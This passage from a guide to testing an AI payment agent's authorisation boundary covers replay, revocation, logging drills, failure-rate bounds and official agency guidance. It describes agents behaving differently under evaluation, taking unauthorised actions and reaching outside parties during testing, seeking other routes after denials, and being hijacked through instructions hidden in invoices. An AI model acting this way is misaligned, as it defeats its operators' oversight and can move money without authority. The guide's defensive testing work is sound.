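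Restoring a backup can undo replay protection, revocation and logging at once. Allowances used since the backup was made look unused, and permissions cancelled since then become valid again. If the log was in the same backup, the company also loses the entries that would have revealed both problems.

A log outage can lead to a duplicate payment. The treasurer approves a payment while the log is down, and the mediation point correctly refuses to pay. Nothing changes on her screen, so she approves the payment again when the log returns. If the software queued the first approval and creates an allowance for each approval, the company pays twice, even though each allowance worked only once.

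Two correct approvals can also conflict. He and Yu describe a service that runs on three machines and needs two of them. One agent gets permission to take a machine offline, and another gets permission to take a different machine offline. Each approval is reasonable alone, but together they stop the service. Single-use grants don't prevent this because the agents draw on separate allowances. Similarly, payments by two agents could together overdraw account A, even if it could cover either one.

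In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom say that analysing components separately is not enough, because security risks often emerge from the interactions between them. Jarmak writes that a recovery procedure can pass its test while depending on credentials whose theft would also destroy the recovery path.

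### One combined drill

The company can test these combinations in one evening with six one-cent test invoices, T1 to T6, paid between its own accounts. A script makes the requests from the agent's position. The system issues single-use grants for T1, T2, T4 and T5 at the start. T3 has new bank details, so it needs the treasurer's approval. Before the test, the tester gives the expected results to the outside auditor so that nobody can adjust them afterwards.

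| Time | Request and fault | Expected decision | What the records must show | Debits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21:00 | T1, with no fault | Allow | The full decision and the bank's receipt | 1 |
| 21:05 | Back up the permission store, then request T2 and drop the bank's reply | Allow, then make no second attempt | Outcome "unknown", with the bank's evidence added later | 1 |
| 21:10 | Disconnect the log while the treasurer considers T3. She approves, then approves again after the log returns | Deny the first time, allow the second | Both approvals, the denial and its reason | 1 |
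| 21:20 | Revoke the run's authority while T4 awaits its final check and T5 is on its way to the bank | Deny T4. T5 has already left | T5 sent, then the revocation, then T4 denied | 1, for T5 |
| 21:30 | Restore the 21:05 backup and resend all five grants | Deny all five | The restoration and five denials | 0 |
| 21:40 | Start a new run with a new grant for T6 | Allow | The person who restored the agent's authority | 1 |

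A pass requires exactly five debits of one cent, for T1, T2, T3, T5 and T6.

After the restoration, T4's grant is the most dangerous. If the bank accepts idempotency keys, it will recognise the other four payments as repeats, but not T4, which it has never received. The restored store lists T4's grant as valid and unused because it has lost the revocation. The company can deny the payment only if it has invalidated all the old grants or kept its revocations outside the backup. An ordinary replay test would miss this problem because it resends a grant that someone has already used.

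The drill can fail even if the payments are correct. At 21:25, the auditor takes a fingerprint of the log, and after the restoration asks for proof that the log still begins with the same entries. An independent reviewer then re-runs each decision from the records. Staff may open an emergency route during an outage, so throughout the evening a second script uses the agent's own credentials to try to submit a one-cent payment directly to the bank, which should refuse every attempt.

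A harder version of the test kills the gateway mid-payment, at each of the five crash points that He and Yu identified but did not test.

| The gateway crashes after | Debits at the bank |
|---|---|
| Claiming the allowance | 0 |
| Obtaining the bank credential | 0 |
| Authorising the payment to go out | 0 |
| Contacting the bank | 0 or 1 |
| Receiving the bank's confirmation, but before saving it | 1 |

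In all five cases, the allowance must stay used and the restarted gateway must not retry the payment.

### Proofs, rule tests and samples

A proof covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, including cases that nobody has tried. The restoration at 21:30 breaks He and Yu's assumption that nobody returns the store to an earlier state, so their proof of single use no longer applies and something else has to stop the old grants. A tester can usefully list a proof's assumptions and try to break each one in the deployed system.

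A deterministic test checks one rule on one input. If the mediation point denies a payment of 5,000.01 euros, and only the stored inputs affect the decision, running the test another 300 times provides almost no new evidence. Testing a new kind of input is more useful. Repetition is useful for tests that depend on timing, such as those that send simultaneous requests, because each run can produce a different order of events.

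He and Yu report that all 58 of their implementation tests pass, and describe them as functional tests rather than estimates of how often attacks succeed. They also set up the tests so that a missing component causes a failure. Otherwise, the software might skip a test and the summary would still show no failures.

The company needs to test a sample of cases when the outcome varies in ways that nobody can list, for example when a model judges requests or an attacker chooses the wording. Sampling gives only an estimate of the failure rate, and the number of trials limits how low a rate the company can claim.

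### What a clean run supports

Suppose a check fails on a share p of attacks. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n of them is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials, none of which failed | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 25 | About 11% |
| 48 | About 6% |
| 300 | About 1% |
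| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

The second row applies to Aegis's 48 attacks. Even the 1% in the third row is only limited reassurance against a persistent attacker. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of 100 will succeed.

These bounds also assume that the trials resemble the attacks the company will meet. If someone wrote the 48 attacks by rewording five basic tricks, and all versions of a trick succeed or fail together, the set is closer to five trials than 48, and the bound for five is about 45%. No number of old attacks gives a bound for an attacker who studies the check and then designs something new.

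A single failure in 48 trials raises the bound to about 9.5%. If the company fixes the fault and tests again, it should start a new count, because the earlier successes came from a different version of the system. Dropping only the failed trial would make the new version look better tested than it is.

### A script first, then a live model

A model can refuse an attacker's instruction before any request reaches the boundary. Suppose a tester plants 300 instructions in invoices and the model ignores 290 of them. If the mediation point blocks the ten requests that result from the others, no money moves in any of the 300 runs. However, only ten runs tested the mediation point, so the upper bound on its failure rate is about 26%, not 1%. If the company later switches to a model that obeys more often, it will be relying on a boundary it has hardly tested.

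In their boundary tests, He and Yu used a script because it sends the forbidden request every time. A script can also send 32 requests at once or delay one until just after a revocation, which would be hard to arrange with a model.

But the script tests only what its author thought of. A live model may combine permitted tools in an unexpected order, look for another route after a denial or find a forgotten password. Testing with a live model also shows whether the boundary lets ordinary work finish. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend testing with several agents and trying to draw out abilities that a model does not normally display. They warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so a good test result is weak evidence of how an agent will behave in real use.

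For each live run, the tester should report whether the model made the request, whether the request reached the mediation point, what the mediation point decided, and what changed at the bank. When a model finds a new route, the tester can script it and rerun the script after every later change.

Tests with live models need their own boundary. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga says that four AI developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation between July and October 2026. In about half of them, an agent reached an outside party. Some of Anthropic's test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, although the models had been told they were offline. A company running such tests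 should therefore check from outside that its test network is closed before it starts a model.

### When the boundary enforces a bad rule

A boundary can work correctly and still allow harm, as in KedgeFlow's loose-policy test. The joint guidance describes a more ordinary case, in which an organisation gives an agent broad permission to change files so that it can install security updates. An insider asks the agent to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even though the insider isn't in the privileged IT group.

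A perfect mediation point would have enforced those permissions and allowed the deletion. To find such faults in the policy, the company needs a judgment made independently of it. The treasurer can judge a set of requests without seeing the written rules, and the tester can compare her decisions with what the policy permits and what the mediation point allows.

| Request | Treasurer | Written policy | Mediation point | Fault |
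|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 1,840 euros for invoice 4471 | Allow | Allow | Allow | None |
| Pay 4,840 euros for the same invoice | Deny | Allow | Allow | Policy |
| Pay 18,400 euros for the same invoice | Deny | Deny | Allow | Enforcement |
| Pay an approved invoice of 5,200 euros for urgent repairs | Allow | Deny | Deny | Policy, if the treasurer is right |
| Pay 4,840 euros, with an old 3,000-euro limit still loaded | Deny | Allow | Deny | Both |

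In the last row, two faults cancel out. A tester who checked only the bank statement would record a pass, and updating the mediation point to the current policy would let the wrong payment through. The company should therefore report enforcement and policy results separately. An engineer can fix the fault in the third row, but only someone with authority over payments can decide whether to change the rule in the fourth.

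### What official bodies ask for

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a February concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asks the public how organisations should control agents. It sets no requirements, whereas the joint guidance makes recommendations. CISA (2026), the US cyber defence agency and one of the guidance's six authors, announced it on 1 May.

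| Property | Questions from Booth and colleagues | Recommendations from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | How can an agent prove its authority for a specific action? | Make a central policy decision on each request | Whether the decision covers the exact arguments |
| Denial | None directly | Stop and refer uncertain cases to a person | What must be true at the target after a denial |
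| Replay protection | None directly | Require a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call | Whether two fresh requests can use one permission |
| Logging | How can agents log actions and intent in a "tamper-proof and verifiable manner"? | Give agents no write access to logs, and have a person review requests to delete them | How an outsider would detect changes by the operator |
| Revocation | How should organisations issue, update and revoke agents' keys? | Remove elevated rights as soon as the work ends | How many seconds revocation may take |

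A company could follow every recommendation in the table and still fail the drill, for example by accepting T4 after the restoration. The agencies recommend chaos testing, in which testers deliberately break parts of a running system, and regular third-party reviews, but they don't set an interval or a pass mark for either.

They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which arguably rules out paying suppliers. In one of their examples, a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, approves payments under the agent's trusted identity and leaves audit logs that look legitimate.

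NIST's later work comes closer to the five properties. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes design tenets that NIST published on 27 October 2026, after receiving more than 600 responses to the concept paper. The tenets include minimal, temporary and revocable access, deterministic access decisions, and a tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter. That record is a significant change, because the concept paper had asked how agents could log their own actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet, and plans demonstrations followed by a practical guide.

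Eleven days earlier, NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency had published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents exceed their instructions. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices include drills, independent external auditors and a monitored gateway for network traffic. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that organisations should confirm containment before agents resume work.

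The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but they may also apply to those that deploy them. They define a "control incident" as one that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. This excludes a payment caused by an instruction that an attacker hid in an invoice, so a company that adopted the definition would still need its own procedure for such payments. Mitiga's co-founder objects that the monitoring practices cover the model, the harness, the machine and the network but omit the identities, grants and tokens through which a deployed agent acts. He has a commercial interest in security monitoring, but the omission matters for a company whose main evidence is a record of grants and decisions.

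MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST intends to update its incident-response guidance and is examining how logging practices should change for AI.

### Who runs the tests and what they keep

The engineers who built the boundary should write and run the scripted tests, because they know where it is likely to break. Someone else should run the combined drill, and the outside auditor should choose some of the faults without telling the engineers. The treasurer should judge the policy cases. If the same administrator writes the policy, operates the log and grades the drill, outsiders can learn little from a pass.

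The company should run the scripted tests after every change to a tool, role, policy or piece of boundary software. A reasonable schedule for the combined drill is once a quarter, and again after any real restoration or major outage. The company should repeat the live-model tests when it changes the model or the harness, even if the boundary stays the same, because a different model may try different routes.

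For each test, the company should keep all software and policy versions, the expected results, the raw logs and the bank statement. It should also keep records of failed, repeated and skipped trials. He and Yu count authorisation decisions, grants, claims, requests to the target and completed changes separately, and leave a stage blank if they did not measure it. The same practice would stop a company from presenting 300 runs without incident as 300 blocked attacks.

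The retention period has to be long enough to cover incidents discovered late. Mitiga's co-founder cites a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days, and a breach by Google's Gemini that Google took roughly four months to confirm. A company that deleted its detailed records after 30 days could not have re-run the decisions behind either incident.
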